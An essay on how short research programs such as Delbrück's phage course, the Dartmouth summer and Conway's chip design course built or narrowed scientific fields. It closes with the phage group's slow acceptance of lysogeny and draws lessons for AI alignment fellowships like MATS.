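# How Short Research Programs Shape New Scientific Fields, and What That Implies for AI Alignment

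## Short research programs and the three views of their influence

A short research program is an organized course, working summer or fellowship, lasting from a few days to a few months, that brings people into a line of research. Researchers in several fields trace their field's origin to one. Molecular biologists point to a three-week course on the viruses of bacteria that the physicist Max Delbrück first taught in 1945, and AI researchers to a summer that a small group of scientists spent at Dartmouth College in 1956. These origin stories raise the question of whether a few weeks of shared work can set the direction of a science. One possible drawback is that people who learn the same methods together may also learn to overlook the same things.

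The question has practical importance for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers disagree about what would solve their problem. Some study the internal workings of models (interpretability), some design safeguards that should hold even when a model works against its users (control), and others look for the conditions under which people could justifiably trust an AI system (agent foundations). Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships of about three months. One of these, MATS, began as a trial in late 2021, when ozhang, evhub and Victor W announced a plan to get more people working on alignment theory (*ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, 2021). By August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. A fellow's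 project usually grows out of a mentor's interests, so the choice of mentors affects which lines of work gain people.

### Research schools, the longer-lived relative

Historians of science have studied a similar institution, the "research school", for decades. *Research Schools and Their Histories* (Servos, 1993) gives the standard definition, from the historian Gerald Geison. In a research school, a few established scientists pursue one fairly coherent research programme alongside advanced students at the same institution, in "direct, continuous social and intellectual interaction". The classic case is Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen in the 1840s.

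Servos suspects that laboratory skill is the smaller part of what the students take away. He puts more weight on guidance about how the problems of a discipline relate to one another, and on the enthusiasm that some teachers inspire by example. He also concedes that historians have not established what students take away, and that their claims for the importance of research schools stay incomplete until they do.

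Nineteenth-century chemists already saw a drawback to research schools. August Kekulé advised, "Free yourselves from the spirit of the school," and his contemporaries often used "school" as an insult for a group with an unreasoned attachment to a pet theory. Servos reports that historians since about 1970 have mostly set this worry aside, partly because eminent scientists so often come out of the laboratories of other eminent scientists. That pattern is weaker evidence for the value of schools than it seems, because eminent scientists can also choose the most promising students.

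A short program has the established scientists and the learners but lacks the continuity, because everybody goes home after three weeks. If its influence lasts, it does so through a technique, a textbook, or letters between people who met there. The historian Derek de Solla Price used the term "invisible college" for a network of perhaps a hundred researchers who exchange manuscripts and meet at conferences, and a short program is one plausible way to start such a network. Running the program every year can also help, since each run produces a new cohort of people who went through it together.

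### Four kinds of program

In a laboratory course, students practice a set of experiments until they can do them in their own laboratories. The model is the phage course (a phage is a virus that infects bacteria). According to the outline that Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) sent to interested people, students would alternate half-days at the bench with half-days of working through their results, and would take an admission test in arithmetic and elementary calculus. The course ran for 26 successive years, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Students leave a course like this with a technique and with common materials and measures, so measurements from different laboratories can be compared. The microchip design course that Lynn Conway taught at MIT in 1978 was also of this type, although her students drew circuits instead of growing viruses.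 Conway (1981) explains in *The MPC Adventures* that their projects also tested the design method.

In a working summer, people who already work near a problem spend some weeks in one place trying to make progress on it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, from 1955, the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues expected "a significant advance" from one summer. A working summer officially has no students, and it has no curriculum. Participants pass on less formal things to each other, such as a name for the subject and some knowledge of who is trying what. They may also attend only part of the program. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, finds that only three people stayed for the whole Dartmouth project.

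Training institutes teach ready-made tools to people with careers elsewhere, who take the tools back to their old jobs. Newell and Simon, in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, describe one they directed in 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, where psychologists and sociologists learned to program a computer to imitate human thinking. The Manne Economics Institute did something similar for judges. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, report that it trained almost half of US federal judges. Judges are not researchers, but their long record of written decisions makes it possible to measure what changed after they attended.

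The mentored fellowship comes closest to a research school. A newcomer spends two or three months on a project under an experienced researcher. At MATS, each fellow joins a stream, which is a mentor or small group of mentors with a research agenda and the fellows who work on it. Fellows can watch a mentor drop one idea and pursue another, which is hard to learn from a manual. They may still have little contact with their mentor. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week, or at least twelve hours over twelve weeks, plus messages in between.

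Some programs fit more than one of these categories. Conway's laboratory course, for example, led her group to run short courses for university teachers, which were much more like a training institute. *The M.I.T. 1978 VLSI System Design Course* (Conway, 2000), her later account, names the 32 students who took the original course. MATS has changed mostly in scale since its first full cohort, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*).

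| Program | Year | Length | Size | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage course, Cold Spring Harbor | 1945, then yearly | 3 weeks | 6 students at first; over 400 in all | Teach the techniques and recent results of phage research | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory; National Academy of Sciences |
| Dartmouth summer project | 1956 | About 8 weeks | About 20 people; 3 to 8 on a given day | Make progress toward machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves | Solomonoff |
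| RAND institute | 1958 | 3 weeks, plus a preliminary week | 20 participants | Spread computer simulation of thinking to graduate programs in the social sciences | Newell and Simon |
| Manne institute | 1976–1998 | 2 weeks | Almost half of federal judges over its run | Teach economics to sitting judges | Ash and colleagues |
| Mead-Conway chip design course, MIT | 1978 | 14 weeks | 32 students; over 80 universities offered such courses by 1980–81 | Teach and test a simpler way to design chips | Conway |
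| MATS | Since 2021 | 10 to 12 weeks; 6 to 12 more for some, in months | 31 fellows in summer 2022; 120 in summer 2026 | Train researchers in AI alignment and security | MATS |

Dartmouth's organizers were the only ones who expected the summer itself to produce the advance. The other organizers mainly wanted more people to be able to do what a few already could. This difference matters for judging success, because a program can miss its stated aim and still earn a reputation for founding a field. Solomonoff acknowledges that Dartmouth missed its aim, at least collectively.

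### Agendas, taste and the questions a field leaves out

A research agenda is a ranked set of questions together with the methods accepted for answering them. Two laboratories with the same questions have different agendas if they disagree about which to pursue first. An approach is broader and can include several agendas. It is one way of trying to solve a field's central problem, based on particular assumptions about what would work.

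Research taste is a researcher's judgment in picking problems and methods before results are in. Taste is harder to inspect than an agenda because people rarely write it down. It is presumably a large part of what Servos means by lessons about "where to look for questions, how to phrase them". But it need not come from training. MATS now assesses applicants to its empirical track for research taste, before any mentor has taught them.

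Homogenization is a fall in the variety of agendas or tastes among the people who go through a program or field, so establishing it requires evidence from more than one point in time. MATS reported that 52% of the presentations in its winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability. That shows a concentration, but showing that the program reduced variety would require a comparison with earlier cohorts or with the same people before they arrived.

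Fields also leave questions out, through deliberate restrictions or blind spots, which are easy to confuse from a distance. A deliberate restriction is a stated decision to set some questions or materials aside for now. A blind spot is a question that matters to the field's own aims but that its members' shared training keeps them from seeing or taking seriously.

Suppose a summer course trains people to study how songbirds learn their songs, and the instructors have everyone work on one species of finch. They explain in the course handout that they are leaving out birds that keep learning new songs as adults until several laboratories can reproduce each other's results on the simpler case. Because the instructors chose this restriction deliberately and printed their reason, a student can disagree with it and can tell when to lift the restriction.

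The same instructors teach everyone to record each bird alone in a soundproof box, because the recordings come out clean. The graduates come to think of a good recording as one with a single bird in it, though nobody has decided that the presence of other birds makes no difference to learning. Some years later an outsider submits recordings from a crowded aviary, in which young birds seem to copy some neighbors and ignore others. The reviewers, who all took the course, reject the paper because the recordings are noisy. This is a blind spot, because the field set out to explain how birds learn songs and the outsider's question is part of that.

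A restriction can also become a blind spot. Suppose the handout omits the sentence about adult learners from the fifth year on. When a visitor asks students in the sixth year why they still work on the same finch, they answer that it is the standard bird to use.

Early phage research had something of both. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" under which his colleagues knowingly concentrated on seven viruses of one bacterial strain so that they could compare results. A student project in the laboratory's 1945 report describes a less deliberate selection, in which investigators probably throw out "difficult" viruses early on because they grow badly under standard conditions. At least one person, the student Phyllis Margaretten, had noticed this and was trying to bring one such virus under control.

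### Three views

The first view is that short programs build fields by giving scattered people a technique, a vocabulary and contact with each other. A field then forms sooner than it otherwise would, or forms where none would have. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* calls that course "instrumental in shaping the field of molecular biology", and Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes the 1956 summer as "the birth of this field of research".

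Others agree that the programs influence fields but worry that they narrow them, because the shared examples and standards that let a cohort work together also make its members alike. Those members later train students and review papers, so the next generation may also miss whatever they never learned to notice.

The third view is that short programs get credit that belongs to other causes. On this view, the people who attended were already entering the subject, and money or new instruments were already drawing others in, so the field would have developed anyway. Solomonoff notes that some writers regard the Dartmouth summer as "a piece of AI mythology".

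If the third view is right, the claim about building fails, but a program can still narrow a field without changing anyone if it admits people with one kind of taste and gives them the money, the contacts and the jobs.

### Where the views part

Much depends on whether programs change people or only select them. A selection effect occurs when observers credit a program with a difference between participants and others that existed beforehand. Of some 130 students in the first ten phage courses, at least 30 became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück. Its writer concludes only that the course must have confirmed an interest they already had. He is right to be careful, because the count would be the same whether the course had converted all 30 or none. A better test, though a rare one, compares people who attended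 with equally eager people who did not, or had not yet. Ash and colleagues could make this comparison for the judges because the Manne institute had more applicants than places and admitted them first come, first served, but their method captures only short-run effects.

The views also differ on the role of lasting ties among alumni. Someone can use a technique for decades without contacting anyone from the course, but pursuing a research agenda probably requires colleagues. On the field-building view, these ties are one of the main things a program produces. On the narrowing view, their effect depends on whom else the network includes, because alumni who talk only to each other may reinforce habits that people with other training can correct. A skeptic would ask whether the alumni would have met within a year or two anyway, since small fields have few conferences.

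A shared taste often does a field little harm, and giving it to newcomers can help a good deal when the field has a method that works but too few people who can use it. Before the phage treaty, most workers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, and could hardly build on one another's results. A shared taste is riskier when nobody knows which approach will work, because most of the field's effort then goes into a guess. How much harm this does depends on how soon researchers can tell that an approach is failing, and on whether anyone has kept working on the alternatives.

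## The view that short programs build fields

The best evidence for this view comes from Delbrück's phage course at Cold Spring Harbor. Very few people worked on phage when the course began. Delbrück had met Salvador Luria at the end of 1940, and according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück, Luria later remarked that the two of them were probably the only people interested in phage from a molecular biology perspective. From 1941 they and a few colleagues spent summers experimenting at Cold Spring Harbor. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's report for 1945 said that this work had aroused some interest among biologists, but that the number of people who knew the techniques well was "exceedingly limited". So the course was meant to fix a shortage of skill, and it could draw on some existing interest.

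### Three weeks of counting

The Exploratorium's *Model Organisms* describes a phage as little more than a strand of DNA inside a protein coat. About half an hour after one phage infects a bacterium, the bacterium bursts and releases some 200 new phages. Delbrück's group wanted to know how one phage gives rise to 200 like itself, and they hoped to learn from the answer what a gene is.

Phages are too small to see with an ordinary microscope, but they are easy to count. A student spreads a diluted sample on a plate of nutrient jelly along with many bacteria. The bacteria grow into a cloudy film, but wherever a phage has landed, it and its descendants kill the surrounding bacteria and leave a clear spot called a plaque. Each plaque therefore represents one phage in the sample. If a tenth of a milliliter of a millionfold dilution gives 50 plaques, the original stock held 50 × 1,000,000 ÷ 0.1,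 or 500 million phages per milliliter.

The admission test covered the multiplication and division of large numbers because students had to do sums like this. It also covered exponential functions, which they needed because phages meet bacteria at random. If a student adds an average of *m* phages per bacterium and all of them attach, a fraction e^(−*m*) of the bacteria escapes infection. With one phage for every ten bacteria, about 90% escape, and only about 5% of the infected ones have more than one phage. With five phages per bacterium, fewer than 1% escape, and nearly all the rest have more than one. The students ran the same experiment under both conditions, which the course outline called single and multiple infection.

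The outline from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory set out nine half-days at the bench. On the first, students grew a stock of phage, counted it, isolated a new phage from fecal material and picked out the rare bacteria that survived exposure to a phage. They spent part of the next three sessions purifying these resistant mutants and testing which phages each one resisted. They also used antisera (blood serum with antibodies against a particular phage) to sort phages into groups and measure how fast a serum inactivated them. They spent most of the remaining sessions on the one-step growth experiment.

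In a one-step growth experiment, the student lets phages attach to bacteria for a few minutes, then dilutes the mixture so heavily that any new phages are unlikely to infect more bacteria. The student plates samples at intervals and counts the plaques. The count stays flat at first, because an infected bacterium makes one plaque however many phages it contains, and jumps when the bacteria burst. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1946) reported an experiment from the summer of 1946 in which the count for a phage named T5 stayed at about one per infected bacterium for 37 minutes, then reached 102 after 45 minutes and about 300 after 55. The curve gives the two basic measurements of phage growth, the delay before bursting and the yield per bacterium.

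That experiment tested whether finished phages exist inside the bacterium before it bursts. The experimenter cut the infection short by adding a second phage, T6, and then counted only the T5 by plating on a mutant bacterium that T6 could not infect. Adding T6 after 15 minutes left at most 1.8 new T5 phages per bacterium, compared with up to 14 after 20 minutes and up to 74 after 25 minutes. These preliminary results suggested that phages build up inside the cell well before it bursts. Students had practiced nearly every step (the antiserum, the dilution, the resistant mutant, the growth curve) in the course the summer before.

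Delbrück, himself a physicist, designed the course for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Physicists probably found the subject approachable because they already knew the mathematics and could start experimenting without years of anatomy or taxonomy. The problem of the gene was presumably the larger attraction. Three people from physics departments or nuclear research took the course in 1947: Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, Philip Morrison of Cornell, and Aaron Novick of Argonne National Laboratory.

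Szilard and Novick had only just learned to count plaques, but they were already doing phage experiments on heredity that same summer. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1947) reported that they infected bacteria with two phages at once, one of which carried a mutation. Some of the offspring had swapped the mutant trait. The experiment was preliminary and did not settle the question they had asked.

### The phage treaty

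The students could build on each other's results because the phage treaty was already in place. Suppose that, before the treaty, one laboratory found a yield of 190 phages per bacterium and another found 109. The difference might have come from the virus, the bacterium or the plating technique. Nobody could have told which, so nobody could have used the two numbers to learn about phage in general.

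The 1944 treaty specified the phages T1 to T7 (the T stands for "type") and strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* as their host. Laboratories that followed it could rule out differences in virus or host as explanations for their disagreements. Even the strain of the host matters. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* (Subedi and Barr, 2021) reports about 190 new T4 phages from each bacterium of strain B but only 109 from each bacterium of strain K-12, which belongs to the same species. Two careful laboratories using the same phage on different strains could therefore have disagreed by almost a factor of two.

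The treaty left differences in technique, which could be large. Margaretten's "difficult" virus made no plaques without salt, and on slightly thin plates it made none unless she doubled the broth in the jelly. Even with a list of approved viruses, laboratories could not have compared results if each had its own recipe for plates. The course filled this gap by giving people a shared recipe.

Because the virus, host and technique were fixed, researchers could treat each other's findings as facts about their own material. In the summer of 1945, Joseph Reynolds, an assistant in that year's course, used a catalog that two Cold Spring Harbor researchers, Demerec and Fano, had already made of the mutations that make strain B resistant to one or more of the seven phages. They had concluded that these mutations occur independently of one another. Reynolds tested this more severely by accumulating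 five mutations in one bacterium, until it resisted all seven phages. Each step matched a mutation in the catalog, and the mutations appeared about as often as in the original strain, except for the one against T2, which was very rare to begin with. With a different bacterium, Reynolds would have had to compile a new catalog before he could start.

Agreement between two laboratories also became informative. Seymour Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and Mark Adams of New York University both took the course in 1946. Cohen found by chemical analysis that bacteria infected with T2 make DNA at a steady rate. In 1947 Adams and a colleague followed the same process by measuring how much ultraviolet light the culture absorbed. They saw production of nucleic acid stop for five to ten minutes after infection and then rise in a straight line, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recorded this as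 a confirmation of Cohen's work. Because both men had used T2 on strain B, the agreement could not be a coincidence between two different viruses.

The standard has lasted much longer than the course. Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar later produced a large collection of T4 mutants and shared it freely with other laboratories, according to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*. Biologists still use the T phages. Subedi and Barr compared two present-day stocks of T4, one Australian and one American, with a stock sealed in glass in 1972. They found 8 and 13 differences in a genome of about 169,000 letters, and no difference in how the phages grew. The treaty's drawback was that it left other phages aside, and critics of such standards start with that objection.

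### From two people to a specialty

The course grew from six students in 1945 to twelve in 1946 and fifteen in 1947. It was also cheap. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's income from summer course tuition in 1945 was $120, out of a total income of about $28,000. Most of the first six students had doctorates, and one, Stuart Mudd, was a professor of bacteriology. When the class doubled in 1946, the students had to work in pairs to save materials. The laboratory judged that this worked well because several of them were highly qualified bacteriologists who taught the others. The work improved, and Delbrück could add harder experiments.

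Adams, one of the twelve students in 1946, was teaching the course alongside Delbrück a year later and went on to run it. Lark (2015) recalls in an oral history that when he was a young man looking for a summer job, Szilard told him he did not need one and should take a course instead. Szilard and Novick settled on the phage course, Lark wrote to the laboratory, and Adams accepted him. Former students were by then both recommending and admitting newcomers, without Delbrück having to do either.

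The course trained about 15 people a year for 26 years. Its first ten runs produced 30 or more phage workers and bacterial geneticists, about 23% of the students. That is a high proportion for three weeks of instruction, though some of them would surely have entered the field anyway. The figure also leaves out people who took the methods into other subjects. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits the phage course and its successors with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world. He adds that their published manuals extended this influence. The manuals gave step-by-step protocols, so people who never attended could also learn the methods.

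Delbrück also organized phage meetings, which brought researchers back together after they had gone home. The first, in Nashville in 1947, drew eight people. He moved the meetings to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950, and according to the National Academy of Sciences they continued there every year through 1981, with hundreds of participants. Interest in viruses generally grew even faster. Cobb (2013) recounts that 272 scientists attended the laboratory's 1953 annual symposium, which was devoted to viruses and included many papers on phage.

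The sociologist Nicholas Mullins used this history to explain how a few scattered people turn into an established branch of science. *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) divides the process into four stages. The first is a "paradigm group", a few people who agree on what the problem is and how to attack it but have little regular contact. They become a "communication network" when they start exchanging results and recruiting others. In the "cluster" stage, members gather around a few centers, train students there and think of themselves as a group with a common style. Finally, the cluster becomes a "specialty", with its own positions, meetings and publications, and a newcomer can join it without knowing the founders.

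The head counts fit this sequence fairly well. Delbrück and Luria in 1940 were about as small as a paradigm group can be. The eight people in Nashville look like a communication network, and the yearly meetings with hundreds of participants look like a specialty. The cluster stage is harder to see in attendance figures because it depends on where people worked and who trained whom. Luria's laboratory at Indiana University is one example of a cluster. His first doctoral student there was James Watson, who soon joined the larger phage community, according to the encyclopedia entry *Luria, Salvador Edward (Salvatore)*.

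Mullins's stages help show when a short program can be useful. A course can do little before there is a paradigm group, since nobody would know what to teach. It is most useful while the network is forming, when newcomers need both the technique and an introduction to the people who use it. But a field can also pass through these stages without a short program. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) mapped co-authorship in eight scientific fields from their beginnings to maturity, and found that small, disconnected groups give way to one large connected network as a field develops. If fields usually mature this way, the fact that phage researchers became connected is weak evidence that the course connected them. The histories of individual students, such as Adams and Lark, are better evidence because they show that the course made some of the connections.

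### Chip design, 1978 to 1981

One success could be due to Delbrück's personality or to phages being unusually convenient to work with. The spread of a new way to design microchips is a useful second case because the people, the subject and the decade were all different.

In the mid-1970s, a team of specialists needed several months to a year to design a complex digital chip. Each manufacturer had its own layout rules, often 40 pages long, which specified how wide the wires must be and how far apart. People outside the semiconductor companies could hardly get a chip made. Carver Mead, a specialist in device physics at Caltech, and Lynn Conway, a computer engineer at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, wanted people who designed computer systems to be able to design the chips as well.

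Conway's main simplification, described in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (Conway, 2012), was to write the layout rules as ratios. She took the largest of a factory's minimum dimensions and called half of it lambda (λ). Metal wires had to be at least 3λ wide, and wires on the other layers at least 2λ. In the process Conway's group used in 1978, λ was 3 microns, so a metal wire was 9 microns wide. A year later λ was 2.5 microns, and the same wire became 7.5 microns wide without anybody redrawing the design. The rules fitted on two pages. They wasted some space on the chip, which Conway accepted because factories were improving so fast that spending a few extra months squeezing a layout would gain little.

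Designers who followed the lambda rules, like researchers who followed the phage treaty, gave up some local advantage so that others could use their work. A designer could reuse a circuit from another university, much as Reynolds could reuse a catalog of mutations.

Conway tested the method in her MIT course in the fall of 1978, with nine faculty and staff members sitting in. She lectured for seven weeks, then gave the students seven weeks to design chips. On December 6 she sent their 19 projects over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, to her colleagues in California. They merged the projects into one layout so that the students could share the manufacturing cost. The finished chips were on their way to MIT on January 18. One student's chip for rotating and mirroring images worked completely. Another student, Guy Steele, designed an entire microprocessor for the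 programming language LISP. It failed only because of three wiring errors.

A course that succeeds under its inventor may fail under anyone else, and Conway was aware of this. In her 1981 lecture, Conway recalls asking herself whether the course could travel "without one of the principals running" it. Her group prepared for this in three ways during 1979:

- They recorded an intensive version of the course on videotape and used the tapes in short summer courses for university teachers.
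- Every teacher who finished received Conway's instructor's guide, to use as a script. It contained her complete lecture notes from MIT, which ran to hundreds of handwritten pages, along with homework assignments.
- They promised to manufacture the students' designs from every participating university, and to return the chips within a month of the end of the course.

The promise to manufacture the chips was the risky part. Mead opposed it because he thought each university should make its own arrangements with manufacturers, and he worried that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would get the credit. Conway thought his approach depended too much on undocumented personal expertise to work for a dozen universities by that fall. She went ahead, and the disagreement more or less ended their collaboration. In the first run, 124 designers from twelve universities submitted 82 projects by December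 4, 1979, and Conway's group shipped the chips 29 days later. Sharing the masks and wafers cut the cost to a few hundred dollars per project, whereas a prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months.

| | MIT course, fall 1978 | First shared run, fall 1979 | Second shared run, spring 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Designers | 32 students | 124 | Over 250 |
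| Projects | 19 | 82 | 171 |
| Time from deadline to finished chips | About 6 weeks | 29 days | About 6 weeks |

About 12 universities offered the course in the 1979–80 school year, and more than 80 did in 1980–81. Conway later put the total at 120 worldwide within two years. Hewlett-Packard and the computer maker DEC taught it to their own engineers. The manager in charge at Hewlett-Packard valued the course partly because it gave designers a common vocabulary, even for work on other kinds of chip. Jim Clark, a Stanford professor who learned chip design from Conway's group, used the 1979 run to prototype a graphics processor and then founded Silicon Graphics based on that work.

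Conway thought this went so fast because she had put the courses first. New design methods normally spread haphazardly as engineers pass know-how to one another, and textbooks and university courses appear only after industry has adopted the method. She reasoned that teaching the method early would let large numbers of students find its errors sooner, and that their working chips would persuade skeptics that it was sound. This is plausible, and the MIT projects did expose gaps in the textbook before its publication. But Conway is describing her own success, and she had help that most course organizers lack. DARPA began funding chip research in 1980, eventually spending tens of millions of dollars, and it paid for a permanent successor to the manufacturing service. The jump from 12 universities to more than 80 came after that funding began, although Conway reports that the MIT course and the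 1979 run had convinced DARPA to provide it.

### The argument in premises

Defenders of the field-building view can put their case as follows:

1. People cannot contribute to a new line of research until they can do its characteristic work, and a few weeks of supervised practice can be enough to teach them.
2. Results from different places add up only if people use common materials, measures or rules, and a program can spread these to everyone who attends.
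3. Some of the people who attend go on to do research in the field, and some of them teach others.
4. Repeated meetings keep these people in contact, so that they continue to share problems and results after the program ends.
5. A field needs skilled people, comparable results, recruits and lasting contact in order to form. So a short program that supplies them can make a field form sooner, or form where none would have.

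Both cases strongly support the premise about skill. Szilard and Novick were crossing viruses the same summer they took their course, and after one semester only three wiring errors kept Steele's processor from working. All three were exceptionally able, and others might learn less in three weeks, but the argument requires only that some people learn this fast.

The evidence for common materials is about as good, although the course deserves less of the credit in the phage case. Delbrück had negotiated the treaty a year before he first taught the course, which added the shared technique. Conway's rules also came before her course, but she created the manufacturing service later, to make chips for students at a dozen universities.

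The best evidence about recruits is how quickly students became teachers. Adams took one year. Most of the dozen universities that offered the chip course in 1979 had never taught it before, and their teachers had learned the method from tapes and a script.

The premise about meetings rests mainly on the phage case. Even there, the meetings did not come only from the course. The eight people at the Nashville meeting included Thomas Anderson, August Doermann and Alfred Hershey. None of the three had been a student in the first two courses, though Doermann had been an assistant in the first. The chip designers had a yearly conference from 1979 and a magazine from 1980, but they kept in touch largely through the ARPANET. Regular contact may be what matters, and meetings are only one way to get it.

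The premises don't establish the conclusion that the field would otherwise have formed later or not at all. Delbrück's workshops on *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows toward light, come close to testing it. He organized eight of them at Cold Spring Harbor, starting in 1965, in the hope of learning how living things sense their surroundings. Each lasted about two months, and together they attracted more than 100 people over twelve years, according to the National Academy of Sciences. The workshops had the same founder and location as the phage course, and much longer sessions, but *Phycomyces* never became a standard organism on anything like the same scale as phage. A good program can't make a problem solvable, but it probably speeds up a field whose problem can already be solved with the methods it teaches.

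## The view that the same programs narrow fields

The seven phages of the phage treaty all kill the bacteria they infect. Many other phages can also lie dormant inside a bacterium, which then passes them on to its descendants. Biologists call this lysogeny. It bears directly on how viruses reproduce and what a gene is, the two things Delbrück's group most wanted to know. Yet the group took no part in establishing lysogeny, and Delbrück denied that it existed. This makes lysogeny a good test of the claim that people who train together learn to overlook the same things.

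### A virus that bacteria inherit

Temperate phages can lie dormant in a bacterium, while virulent phages always kill it. When a temperate phage infects a bacterium, its DNA may join the bacterium's chromosome and stay dormant there as a prophage. A bacterium that carries a prophage is called lysogenic. It copies the prophage along with its own genes at every division, so all its descendants carry it too. Once in a while a prophage becomes active, and that one cell makes phages and bursts. The other cells are immune to the phages it releases. To detect lysogeny, a researcher puts liquid from the culture on a plate of a different, sensitive strain and looks for plaques. Most bacteria found in nature are lysogenic, according to *Lysogenic Induction*, a later review of how prophages become active.

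The immunologist Jules Bordet and the bacteriologist Oskar Bail described the property in 1925, twenty years before the first phage course. Most researchers did not believe that these bacteria were really free of active phage. Loison, Gayon and Burian (2017), in *The Contributions – and Collapse – of Lamarckian Heredity in Pasteurian Molecular Biology*, attribute this doubt partly to the fact that it was very hard to show that neither the bacteria nor the liquid around them contained ordinary phages. Ordinary phages can persist in a culture if uninfected bacteria multiply faster than the phages kill them, or if nearly all the bacteria are resistant and the phages live on an occasional sensitive mutant. These cultures, called carrier strains, make the same plaques on the test plate as truly lysogenic ones.

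Work on the T phages could not settle the matter, because a bacterium infected with a virulent phage dies and leaves no descendants to inherit anything. Using strain B as the host did not help either, because the dormant phage lambda was later found in the other common laboratory strain, K-12. Even researchers who worked on K-12 every day could miss lambda, since they needed a second, sensitive strain to see its plaques.

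The course's plaque counts were also poorly suited to the question because they were averages over large populations. In a growing lysogenic culture, an average could not show whether every bacterium was leaking a few phages or a few bacteria were bursting and releasing many.

### How the group's taste spread

Around 1949 most microbiologists, including Delbrück, denied that lysogeny existed, according to research by Charles Galperin that Loison and colleagues cite. In denying this, Delbrück went well beyond the treaty.

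Max Delbrück's opinion mattered because younger researchers cared so much about it. He was famous for answering colleagues' new results and hypotheses with "I don't believe a word of it". According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he rarely praised anyone, and people remembered it when he did. *Happy birthday Max Delbruck* (2016), a biographical post on Why Evolution Is True, counts his skepticism and attention to detail as a large part of his legacy.

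Students also picked up Delbrück's standards by spending time around him. Watson recalled that his own approach to science became "indelibly fixed" in the summer of 1948, when he was at Cold Spring Harbor with the Delbrücks, the Lurias and two other young phage workers. The next year many of the group went instead to Pasadena, where Delbrück had become a professor at Caltech. They held seminars several times a week, and Delbrück insisted that results fit "some form of pretty hypothesis", as the National Academy of Sciences recounts. Over a season, a newcomer would learn which results impressed Delbrück. Lysogeny, with its irregular bursts and doubtful cultures, was probably not an attractive subject to present there.

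These recollections are good evidence that taste passed from Delbrück to his students, but they mostly concern whole summers and years in his laboratory. Someone who came only for the three-week course presumably absorbed less. None of the recollections describes a student who wanted to work on lysogeny but gave it up because Delbrück scoffed, which would be the most telling kind of case. Most microbiologists had never taken the course, so it can't explain why most of them shared his disbelief.

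### Lwoff's single bacteria

Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris kept the question open. In the 1930s Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman broke open lysogenic bacteria with lysozyme, an enzyme that does not harm phages, and no phages came out. They concluded that the phage must spend part of its life in a non-infectious form. Eugène Wollman later decided he would have to follow single bacteria instead of populations. He planned to use an unusually large species, *Bacillus megatherium*, and to move the cells with a micromanipulator, but he never did the experiment. French police arrested the couple at the institute in December 1943, at the behest of the Nazis, and both died at Auschwitz.

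Their friend André Lwoff, who had given Eugène Wollman refuge in his laboratory, took up the project in 1949. Lwoff had spent most of his career on protozoa. By his own account, he was uneasy with statistics and preferred to watch individual organisms under a microscope. He had met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor's 1946 symposium and "swallowed everything with enthusiasm", but he did not take the course and was busy with other things. He became interested in the project through a 1948 meeting he had helped organize in Paris, where Delbrück spoke on phage and Phyllis Rountree on lysogeny.

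Lwoff and his assistant, Antoinette Gutmann, put one bacterium in a tiny drop of liquid and let it divide. They moved one daughter to a new drop, used the other for tests or let it multiply, and repeated this for 19 generations. They took great care to have no phages in the liquid or free inside the cells. The nineteenth generation was still lysogenic.

The bacteria had to be inheriting an ability to make phages, because they couldn't simply have shared out phages clinging to the outside of the first bacterium. Each division doubles the number of cells, so for every cell to have a phage after 19 divisions, the first bacterium would have needed at least 2^19, or 524,288, which is absurd.

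Lwoff and Gutmann also found, by watching single cells for long periods, that phages came out in batches from a few dying cells. Now and then a bacterium vanished in less than a second, and phages appeared in the drop. In one group of experiments, the number of phages per bacterium ranged from 9 to 178, with an average of about 72.

Neighboring bacteria often burst at about the same time, so Lwoff suspected that something in their surroundings was triggering this. He and two new collaborators, Lou Siminovitch and Niels Kjeldgaard, went back to mass cultures and statistics to find the trigger. They tried one chemical after another for a month without success. Then Lwoff, partly out of frustration, put the bacteria under an ultraviolet lamp, and nearly the whole culture burst. Lwoff's work with single cells had settled that lysogeny was real, but finding the trigger took the kind of population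 experiment that phage workers were used to.

### The phage group changes its mind

Delbrück's group accepted the Paris results quickly. In March 1950 Delbrück held a virus conference at Caltech, and he published the proceedings as *Viruses 1950* (Delbrück 1950). At the back is a guide to phage research by Delbrück, Watson and seven others from the laboratory. They separated "true" lysogenic strains from carrier strains, reviewed the evidence from *B. megatherium*, and wrote that lysogenic bacteria seemed to be the main reservoir of phages in nature. They acknowledged that reproduction in these strains "differs conspicuously" from what they knew in the T phages. They cited Lwoff's paper while it was still in press.

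One of the nine was Élie Wollman, the son of Eugène and Elisabeth, who had worked on phage and lysogeny in Lwoff's laboratory from 1946 before going to Pasadena to study with Delbrück. He presumably contributed a lot to the section on lysogeny. If so, the group learned of its omission from a newcomer with different training.

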